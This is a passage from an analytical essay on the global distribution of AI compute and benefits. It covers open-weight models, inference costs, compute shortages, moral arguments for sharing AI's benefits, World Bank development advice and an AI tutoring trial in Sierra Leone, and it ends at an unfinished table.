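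How much this matters depends on what a country wants to do. A teacher preparing lessons loses little by using a model that is three months behind, but a bank trying to stop fraud has more to worry about if criminals are using a newer one. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies fraud detection and cyberdefence as areas where outdated models are a particular concern. In such work a model's value depends partly on which models other people have, so giving everyone a good model does not make up for a few people keeping better ones.

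### Whether future models will be open

People who have downloaded V4-Pro can keep it, but they have no right to its successor. The World Bank reports that open models' share of newly released "notable" AI models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. It calls the decline steady, but the share rose in 2023 and 2025 (the yearly figures are 56%, 53%, 45%, 50%, 39% and 40%). The figures also include models whose licences restrict use or forbid commercial use, so the share that anyone can use as freely as V4-Pro must be smaller.

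A falling open share matters less for weights than for most goods, because one excellent open model can serve the whole world even if developers keep the other ninety-nine closed. The number of open models can also rise while their share falls. For a country that trains no models, the gap between the best open model and the best closed one matters more than either figure. The falling share is still a warning, because as fewer developers publish their weights, more depends on the decisions of those who still do.

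Those decisions follow the developers' interests. According to the World Bank, companies tend to open up a technology when they expect to earn more in related markets than they lose by giving it away. That calculation can change. Meta released several strong open models, then paused work on Behemoth, its most powerful one, and launched a new model, Muse Spark, with closed weights. The World Bank adds that other developers may not take Meta's place, because training costs keep rising and leading experts increasingly join large companies, many of which focus on closed models.

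Mozilla, however, reports that between July and September 2026 a major American developer returned to open weights, and that officials in Washington debated banning them but decided against it. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

The second premise has held up reasonably well so far, but it depends on the choices of a few companies and on what their governments allow. If open releases stopped tomorrow, a country relying on them could keep using V4-Pro for as long as it had chips to run it. The model would translate letters as well in 2030 as it does now, but would become steadily less useful against attackers with newer models. An equal share of training compute might then have some value as insurance, but only if it were large enough to train a useful model, alone or with partners.

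### Influence over how the model was made

A country that downloads V4-Pro can train it further on local laws or languages, or change which questions it refuses. But DeepSeek's staff have already made most of the choices that shaped it, and outsiders can see only a few of those choices.

According to DeepSeek's model card, the company trained V4 on public information from the internet and on licensed data. Its research team then produced question-and-answer pairs for the later stages, a small portion of which may have been based on what users had typed. The card doesn't list the sources or include the pairs, and Nvidia's page for the compressed version describes the training data as undisclosed. This is normal for open-weight models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

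If Ghana's government wanted to know why V4-Pro describes a border dispute in a certain way, it could run as many tests as it liked, but it couldn't trace the answer back to the training texts. It could train the model to answer differently, but only after noticing the problem, and it would have had no say in which histories DeepSeek's staff included or left out.

The third premise is weakest here. Use of DeepSeek in Africa shows that many people want what the model can do, and few of them probably care where the company trained it. But it is very little evidence of whether their governments, or some of the same people as citizens, want a say in how the model behaves. Mozilla's report mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Control over how the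 models are made is a large part of what those communities want.

Training a model also builds practical knowledge that nobody can download. The World Bank describes how this knowledge attracts specialists and investors to the places that develop AI, and how they in turn add to it. By its figures, the United States gained an average of about 197 top AI researchers and inventors a month between the end of 2011 and the end of 2024, while India lost about 200 a month. Free weights give an Indian company the same model as a company in California, but they don't give India's researchers a reason to stay. An equal share of compute might give them one if it came with enough money and interesting work.

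## Running a model: the part of AI that is used up

A downloaded copy of V4-Pro does nothing until someone runs it, and the chips that run it can serve only a limited number of people at a time. Every country can have a copy of the same weights, but when one country is using a chip's full capacity, no other country can use that chip.

For each token a model writes, the chips have to fetch weights from memory. One fetch can serve many people's answers at once, so operators group requests together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, for users who each sent 8,000 tokens of text. Up to about 870 users at once, each new user raised the rack's total output. Beyond that, the chips had no spare calculating capacity, and new users only made everyone wait longer. With 25,000 tokens of text per user,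 the rack was full at about 130 users.

### Two countries with the same weights

Upland and Lowland are hypothetical countries with ten million people each. Both have downloaded the same model, and they differ only in how many chips they have. Each running copy of the model needs eight chips, as V4-Pro does in Nvidia's smallest set-ups, and can serve 100 people at once.

| | Upland | Lowland |
|---|---|---|
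| Chips | 80,000 | 800 |
| Copies running, at eight chips each | 10,000 | 100 |
| People served at once | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| People served at once if each task takes 100 times the compute | 10,000 | 100 |

At any moment, Upland can serve one person in ten and Lowland one in a thousand. Downloading more copies of the weights wouldn't help Lowland, because it only has enough compute to run 100 copies at once.

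Running a model can soon take as much compute as training it. The rough estimate for training V4-Pro is almost eight million chip hours. Lowland's 800 chips supply close to that in a year, about seven million, and Upland's chips supply 700 million.

If there is no global cap, Upland can add chips without leaving fewer for Lowland, because factories can make more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold each year. But in any one year, the two countries are bidding for a limited supply. A cap on all AI compute would fix the total, so any compute Upland used would leave less for Lowland, as with a cap on carbon emissions.

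### Paying for better answers

So far both countries have got equally good answers, but Lowland has had fewer of them. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the quality of the answers will increasingly differ too. Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering. Ord cites an estimate from *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) that, up to a point, ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

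When each copy of a model computes for longer, the same chips can run fewer copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. Ord points out that if each copy needed 100 times the compute, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. The last row of the table shows how this would affect Upland and Lowland.

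Free weights are also less valuable if most of the expense lies in running a model, because a country that downloads an open model avoids only the cost of training. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to matter "somewhat" less, for both good and ill. "Somewhat" seems about right, since chips are no use without a good model to run on them.

Training improves a model for everyone who uses it, but extra inference improves answers only for those who pay for it. Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference.

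How much extra compute improves a model's results depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested leading models at the UK's AI Security Institute, giving them far more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow and letting them submit up to 999 answers to the same problem.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
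|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens. Lowland's doctors might therefore lose little with a small token budget, but its mathematicians and network defenders could lose a lot.

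The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was correct, and only 8.3 points when they didn't. Users who can't recognise a right answer will get less from a large budget than these scores suggest.

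Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, which is more worrying for Lowland. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A large budget may therefore help more as models get better.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives an example of what a very large budget can do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) produced the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens. By one outside estimate, a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for the run.

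Based on Epoch AI's figures, Lowland's 800 chips would take about 13 days to write 130 billion tokens for such a project, if they were all Nvidia's newest kind and ran a model the size of Kimi K2.6 on long documents. Nobody else in Lowland could use the chips during that time. Upland's chips would finish the same work in about three hours.

### Compute that ends up in the weights

Ord separates inference at deployment, when a model answers its users, from inference during training, which developers use to make a better model. A developer can run a model for a long time on many problems, keep the best results, and train the next model to produce results of that quality straight away.

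AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, shows both kinds. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves this search had chosen, and the improved network guided the next round's search.

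After training for 40 days on 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is still professional level. By the standard Elo formula, the version without search would win only about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Two countries with identical weights could differ that much in playing strength if only one had enough compute to run the search.

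But the strength that remains without search also came from search, which DeepMind ran once, during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights would have the result without repeating it. Inference during training therefore makes AI more like the theorem, provided the developer publishes the weights, while inference at deployment makes it more like carbon, because each user needs compute again for each task.

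Developers will probably do both. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1, but wrote in October 2025 that there was no sign yet of anyone successfully repeating AlphaGo Zero's full cycle with language models. If that cycle worked, companies could improve their models a great deal before anyone outside knew. Countries waiting for free weights would depend even more on what those companies chose to release.

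A treaty that capped AI compute would have to count inference as well as training, because a model can make up for less training by using more inference. In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10^24 calculations matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference.

### Shortages in 2026

Running models, known as inference, already takes a large part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that organisations were expected to spend about $23 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in 2026, counting only cloud infrastructure designed for AI. That would be the first year in which they spent more on inference than on training.

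Even within the research half, most compute goes to work other than the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a small share of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A treaty that divided only the compute for final runs would leave out most of the compute these companies use.

Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, although its measures of demand were indirect. Supply may have grown faster since then. An analysis from November, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that the world's capacity to run models on long, multi-step tasks had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

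When capacity runs short, providers have to turn some work away. In June 2026 Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded supply, according to a Financial Times report described in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) adds that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens and that some projects were late. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI compute and could presumably have paid more, so a poorer customer can't rely on money to get access during a shortage.

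Chip rental prices rose too. By early September, renting an Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, as 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The newer H200 cost $4.56. These prices fluctuate a lot, but the cloud company Nebius then announced increases of 17–21% on Nvidia chips from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

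At $4.56 an hour each, the eight H200s needed to run one copy of V4-Pro would cost about $320,000 a year. Lowland would spend about $32 million a year to run its hundred copies, even though it paid nothing for the weights.

### Where people can rent AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made what they call the first attempt to map the world's public cloud AI compute, the AI chips that customers can rent from cloud companies. They took a census of the largest companies' data centre locations and sorted countries into three groups.

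- **Compute North** countries host compute that is suitable for developing AI, which includes training.
- **Compute South** countries host compute that is more useful for running models.
- **Compute Desert** countries host no public cloud AI compute at all.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then interviewed experts about the reasons for this pattern. The researchers were mainly interested in who can govern AI. A government can probably impose its rules more easily on AI systems that run on chips inside its borders, so a country might want its own data centres even if its people can already use foreign ones.

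The labels correspond well to the difference between training a model and running one. A developer in a Compute South country can download V4-Pro and rent chips within the country to run it, but would probably have to use chips abroad to train a rival model. In a Compute Desert, free model weights can run only on privately owned machines or on small devices, like the phones used to diagnose cassava disease in East Africa.

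But the groups don't show how much compute each person has. Upland and Lowland could both be in the Compute North if they rented out the same kind of chip, even though one has a hundred times as many chips as the other. The census also leaves out private clusters and university supercomputers, so a country can have useful chips and still count as a desert.

### Why a small budget may be enough

Chip rents have risen, but the cost of a given task has fallen quickly because each answer takes less computing. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $11 next year and about $1.20 the year after.

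A ninefold fall would let Lowland's 100 copies do the work of 900 and Upland's 10,000 do the work of 90,000, so the ratio between them would stay the same. If Lowland's people mainly need letters translated and lessons prepared, they may soon have enough, and Upland's lead would hardly matter. That lead would still matter for fraud detection and cyberdefence, where AI is a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much others have.

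Lowland can also use chips in other countries. Text is cheap to send, and Ord notes that companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than training. Nobody can save idle chip hours for later, so a data centre loses little by selling them to Lowland while its local customers are asleep. During the 2026 shortage, Anthropic reduced its quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times. With remote use, Lowland doesn't have to build data centres, but it still has to pay, and the provider decides whom to serve first when there isn't enough compute for everyone.

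Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that even huge differences in spending will come to matter little. By "meek" models they mean those that people train or run on small budgets. They start from a standard formula for a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts text after training with an amount of compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

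More compute never reduces the 1.7. The other part shrinks by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, so each such increase improves the model less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and multiplies by 3.57 each year. Both benefit equally from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The gap between their losses widens at first, then narrows as both losses approach 1.7. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, although the second developer is spending about 340,000 times as much as the first.

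The gap closes faster for people who only run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that people with a fixed budget per token can run a model effectively nine times larger each year, until they can run the best model and the gap disappears. They found some support for this in test scores, where the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models at any price. When they instead compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

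Their calculation for running models covers answers given without extended reasoning, the case where a small budget hurts least. They argue that longer inference would also have diminishing returns if it trades off against training as Villalobos and Atkinson proposed. The British tests support this for medical answers, but on the hacking exercises, results were still improving at 50 million tokens.

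Gundlach and colleagues admit other doubts. A small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in an ability such as arithmetic, which makes up very little of the text a model learns to predict. They are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from their own output instead of human writing, or for contests in which each side looks for situations its opponent can't handle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. This is only weak evidence against their argument, because the gap also depends on which models developers choose to publish.

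### A slice of compute for everyone

In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested giving everyone a share of the compute used to run a model. He had long supported a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. On the All-In podcast, TechSpot reports, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute", in which everybody gets "a slice of GPT-7's compute" that they could use, resell, or donate to something like cancer research. He gave no further details.

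Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have generated between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on earth, depending on how much text the model had to process for each answer. For tasks with 25,000 tokens of input, an equal share of that output would be about two million tokens a month. On the same assumption about input, Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees were each using about a million output tokens a day, which is about fifteen times an equal share.

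Altman's idea avoids the main objections to equal shares of training compute. Someone trains the model once, so no country wastes compute repeating the work. A slice is also useful at any size. With ten slices, a model can answer about ten times as many questions as with one. A research group with a bigger project could buy slices or ask people to donate them. An equal share of inference compute therefore works much like an equal share of carbon.

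An equal slice of compute is still open to Sen's objection that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A farmer without a phone signal, or someone whose language the model handles badly, would get little from a slice that served an engineer very well. They could sell it, but then they would in effect have a basic income that rose and fell with the price of compute. Caney's question also applies, since it isn't obvious why this one good should be equal when people could have cash and choose what to buy. The best answer is probably that people with cash may not be able to buy compute in a shortage, whereas a slice would guarantee them a certain amount.

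Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that institutions could instead provide compute to researchers as a shared resource, as they do with libraries. A national pool could similarly give a hospital far more than a hobbyist, but unlike with equal shares, somebody would have to decide who deserved how much.

Altman's slices of an OpenAI model would go to people, not governments. TechSpot expected such a scheme to attract scrutiny, especially with OpenAI in control. Lowland's government would still have no say in how the model was made, and people there could lose their slices if OpenAI ended the scheme.

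## Sharing benefits instead of compute: a moral argument and the World Bank's advice

Altman's slice of compute was only an idea, and he would have wronged nobody by dropping it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue more strongly that the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world, so a developer who kept them from most people would be doing something wrong. If they are right, a country that never trains a model can still have a serious complaint about missing benefits, though not about missing compute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are both philosophers, and Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to meet the duty they describe.

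### A claim to benefit, not to a say

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business, and most other doctors had nothing like it until Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, published a similar design in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent without paying royalties, and the belts have since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

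Both designs were non-rival. If other surgeons had copied the forceps, the Chamberlens could still have used them, though they would have lost customers. The family kept its design secret to exclude others, while Volvo had a legal right to exclude others and chose not to use it. An AI developer has much the same choice when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. They count a technology as advanced if it transforms many parts of life and could create enormous value. In their view, people benefit only if they can enjoy the goods or services in practice, so free model weights on a distant server don't count as a benefit to a farmer who has no phone.

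They distinguish this from a right to a say in how technology is governed, which they think people probably also have but don't argue for. Suppose a company gave every child in the world an excellent free tutor, but alone decided which version of history the tutor taught. The company would have gone a long way towards meeting the Central Claim, but no government would have any influence over the lessons. Countries that want compute so they can control how models behave would still lack that control.

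The two claims are somewhat related. In a footnote, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that access to technology can help people deal with one another as equals, as Adam Smith thought a linen shirt did in eighteenth-century Britain. They also list protection from domination among further arguments that they do not develop.

### Five arguments and where they run out

Human rights are the firmest and narrowest of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five grounds. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share "in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a modest reading of human rights, centred on basic needs such as food, health, shelter and education. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to meet those needs, people can have a claim to it that overrides the owner's wish to keep it. A drug that would stop an epidemic is a clear case. They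 concede that AI is not yet necessary in this way for most purposes. But they expect that to change if AI makes better schooling or health care easy to provide, because people's idea of a minimally decent life expands as more becomes possible.

This argument no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met. It could support a hungry family's claim to AI that improves harvests, but not a comfortable office worker's claim to an AI assistant. It also leaves some doubt about who has to act. The duty usually falls first on states, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that when states fail, it can pass to whoever is best able to help, which may be a technology company.

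Beneficence, the duty to do good for others, has no such ceiling. Its most demanding version, act consequentialism, requires everyone always to do whatever has the best overall results. Many philosophers reject this because it asks too much of people or allows a few to suffer for the good of the many. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker principle, that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. This principle covers any kind of benefit and applies to the office worker as well as the hungry family. But it applies only when helping requires little sacrifice, which is a serious problem for a technology as expensive as AI.

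The argument from circumstances of birth starts from the fact that people don't choose where they are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. If such differences are unfair, luckier people may have a duty to reduce them, and sharing technology is one way to do that. The argument gets stronger as the world gets more unequal. But some philosophers doubt that one person's bad luck alone gives others a duty, and even those who accept the duty can ask why people should receive technology rather than money.

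That is close to Caney's question about emissions, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two answers. The first is that technologies such as electricity shape people's opportunities for a long time, so decisions about them matter more than most. The second is that rich countries are not transferring money on the scale that fairness would require, so those who control technology should use the means they have. The second answer depends on politics, because if a large global fund became easier to set up than widespread access to AI, the same reasoning would favour the fund.

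A fourth argument rests on the "global tree of knowledge", the centuries of mathematics and science that AI developers build on but did not produce. The American philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who passively benefit from others' efforts don't usually have to pay for them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers are not passive, because they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to make commercial products. People all over the world also contribute to AI today by mining minerals, teaching future engineers or paying taxes for research, and many get little in return. The World Bank gives an example from Kenya, where some workers who labelled data for leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

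It is harder to show that everyone contributes. A fisher on a remote island may have done next to nothing for AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical way to give contributors what they are owed is to share the benefits with everyone. Even then, people who contributed more might deserve more, so the argument does not support equal shares.

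This argument comes closest of the five to supporting a claim to compute. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that developers could repay part of their debt by investing in the people who will carry science forward. They mention "lost Einsteins", people who would have become inventors if they had grown up with the means. Some of those people would need compute. But a scheme to find and equip them would give most to the places with the most unused talent, and there would be no reason to give each country the same amount.

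Their last argument is about the world economy. Its rules bind nearly everyone, powerful countries enforce them with sanctions, and people who never agreed to them live with the effects. Many philosophers think such a system must be just to all its members. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to the 650 million people who go hungry, the 150 million children whose growth is stunted, and trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. They conclude that everyone with the power to help, including technology companies, has some duty to put this right. But the most direct remedies are changes to trade, regulation and the distribution of wealth. Sharing AI would be one remedy among several, and this argument for sharing it would weaken if the world economy became fairer.

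The arguments have different weak points, so an objection to one often doesn't affect the others. Together they make a good case that nobody is entitled to keep all the benefits of AI, but they are much less clear about how much the rest of the world should get. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that "something significant" is due to everyone, and that inventors may still keep a larger return. A company could claim to have done its part by paying taxes and offering a free chatbot, and the Central Claim gives no figure that would prove it wrong.

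### Does cheap copying answer the cost objection?

The weaker principle of beneficence applies only when helping costs little, so it may not bind leading AI developers, who spend billions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that a cost should be judged against the good it does, and that these costs look minor beside the possible gains from AI. They acknowledge that some philosophers disagree, including Richard Miller, who thinks the absolute cost to the helper matters however much others would gain. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that morality can require real sacrifice, and that well-designed institutions could spread the benefits while still giving inventors a return.

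Cheap copying suggests a simpler reply, because building a model and sharing it have separate costs. Once a model exists, copying it costs almost nothing, so a developer that shares it gives up only what it would have gained by restricting access. Even someone who agrees with Miller could accept a duty to share a finished model on those terms, since it would not require anyone to build one.

Beyond the cost of copying a model, someone has to pay for inference, which comes to about $320,000 a year for a single copy of V4-Pro. Users pay for it if the developer only publishes the weights, but a developer who offers a free service has to pay for it and, in a shortage, may have to turn away paying customers to provide that service.

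The developer may also lose sales. A company loses no revenue by giving a $20-a-month service to a farmer who lives on $3 a day, because the farmer would never have bought it. It can give the service away in poor countries and still charge for it in rich ones. But if it publishes the weights, customers in rich countries can download them too. Publishing weights uses the least of the developer's computing but may lose it the most revenue, and a developer that expects this loss has less reason to train the next model.

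Developers also cannot take back weights once they have released them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing knowledge that people could use to do serious harm, and suggest that developers provide benefits through tools and services instead. That may well be safer, but the developer still controls who gets the service.

### The World Bank's advice to adopt and adapt

The World Bank reaches a similar view about compute, but it starts from what AI can do for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, not from what anyone deserves. These countries often have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural experts. The Bank describes three ways they can benefit from AI.

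- **Adopting** AI means using tools that already exist.
- **Adapting** AI means fitting those tools to local languages, laws and conditions.
- **Advancing** AI means building leading models, and the infrastructure behind them, at home.

The Bank advises nearly all developing countries to adopt and adapt AI now and to consider advancing it later, if at all, mainly because of cost. It projects that five American companies will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output. One supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, contained more than $7 billion of hardware by June 2025. Using AI, by contrast, has become very cheap. Processing a million tokens with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later.

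These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference. The $750 billion pays for serving customers around the world as well as for training, and DeepSeek trained V3, a strong model for its time, in a final run that cost about $5.6 million. A country that wanted its own useful model, rather than the best in the world, could spend far less than the Bank's comparison suggests, though still much more than a country that downloaded one.

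Adaptation matters because a tool that works well in one place can fail in another. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A system that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes rejected more than 20% of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data.

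Fixing such problems takes local data, people who understand the local problem, and some compute. The Bank therefore recommends that governments make compute cheaper for start-ups and researchers, as India has done, and that smaller countries share regional data centres. How much compute a country needs for this depends on what it wants to adapt, but it is usually a tiny fraction of what it would need to train a leading model.

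### Sovereignty as a development trap

Many governments instead want "AI sovereignty", which the Bank describes as ownership or control of the physical resources behind AI, often pursued through local chips, data centres and models. The Bank accepts that this is rational for a country that wants to depend less on others, but warns that it can become a development trap, for three reasons.

Trying to become self-sufficient in AI compute often doesn't work. A local data centre still needs foreign chips, and if a foreign cloud company runs it, the laws of that company's home country may still apply to the data inside. New chip makers also struggle to match the low costs of established large-scale producers.

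Another is that it ties the government to unpopular projects. Data centres need a lot of power. They are spreading faster in Johor than in any other Malaysian state, and residents have objected to the pace. A private developer can respond to such opposition by building in another country, but a government that has promised a national data centre can't, and it may have to pay for delaying or abandoning the project.

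The third reason is duplication. AI gets cheaper when many countries share the same chips, models and applications. Each country that builds separately makes the shared market smaller, which raises costs for the others and gives them a reason to build separately too. Small countries suffer most, because they have the least money and the smallest markets. This waste resembles the loss from ten countries each training their own model, but it extends to every stage of production.

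The Bank argues convincingly against complete self-sufficiency, but no country is completely self-sufficient. Even the United States relies on chips from Taiwan, and chip makers everywhere depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government might want something more modest, such as a fallback or some bargaining power. The Bank's own "middle path" would provide part of that. It recommends buying from several suppliers, making sure one can replace another, using open models, and negotiating together with like-minded countries. The Bank's argument counts against each country using a right to compute on its own, but it does not rule out a right that countries could pool.

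The Bank also warns that today's good conditions may not last. It notes that a smaller share of new models is open, and that companies which own several stages of AI production can bundle their products, shut out rivals and leave customers unable to switch. The major powers control the chips and the big cloud companies, so a country with a free model may still struggle to run it widely. The Bank still thinks that problems at home hold most developing countries back more than geopolitics does.

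This warning is in some tension with the advice to leave advanced models until later, because a country can follow that advice safely only if foreign access lasts long enough for it to build up skills. Malaysia shows that the slow route can work. It spent decades assembling, testing and making simpler chips before a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip in 2025. But a country that starts adapting AI in 2026 can't be sure it will have decades.

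### A tutor in Sierra Leone

Researchers can test whether access to AI improves people's lives. Education is a good area to test, since an AI tutor that explains fractions well would help a lot in countries that are short of teachers. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in the Port Loko district of Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older.

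The researchers took 48 mathematics classes and, within each school and grade, randomly assigned half to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks students questions instead of just giving them answers. The other half had their usual lessons. All the teachers received the same one-day training. The Gemini classes were to use the tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests before and after.

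After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead in mathematics, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That equivalent is large partly because students in those countries usually learn little in a year, only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations on these figures.

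The result is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who took both tests. That is about a fifth fewer than enrolled. Google also helped run this trial of its own product, though it registered its analysis plan in advance.

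Students who started out stronger gained more. The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in a student's starting level, so a student one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one the same distance below it only about 0.06. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, which announced the results for Google DeepMind, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged this and said that tools should give the most help to the students who need it most. Google and Fab AI suspect that lower motivation and weaker reading and digital skills held back the students who started behind.

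The trial also tested much more than access to a model, because the students had devices, trained teachers and time set aside in class, and the model ran on Google's computers. About 69% of the students used Gemini for at least 12 hours. Ghahramani compares this with the roughly 5% who typically take up educational technology voluntarily, but the comparison overstates Gemini's appeal, because these students used it when their teachers told them to. The sensible conclusion is that a good teacher with a good AI tutor can achieve more than the teacher alone.

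### The same tool with different results

Other studies have found less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe mixed evidence on whether working with AI improves people's later performance without it. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test, taken without AI, than developers who had learned the library without it.

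In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, 211 undergraduates at an American college had up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who asked the AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write the essay. Students chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways too. Even so, students with the same access to AI got quite different results from it.

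The World Bank reports a similar pattern among small businesses in Kenya. An AI assistant advised owners through WhatsApp on matters such as stock, customers and marketing, but only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. Sen's point about goods and capabilities applies here too, since two people with the same AI assistant can gain very different amounts from it. In Kenya and Sierra Leone, the people who started ahead gained more.

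### Electricity, reading and a phone signal

Many people can't use AI at all. About two billion people have no internet access, and World Bank figures for 2024 show that many people in sub-Saharan Africa also lack other things they need to use AI.

| In sub-Saharan Africa | Share |
|---|---|
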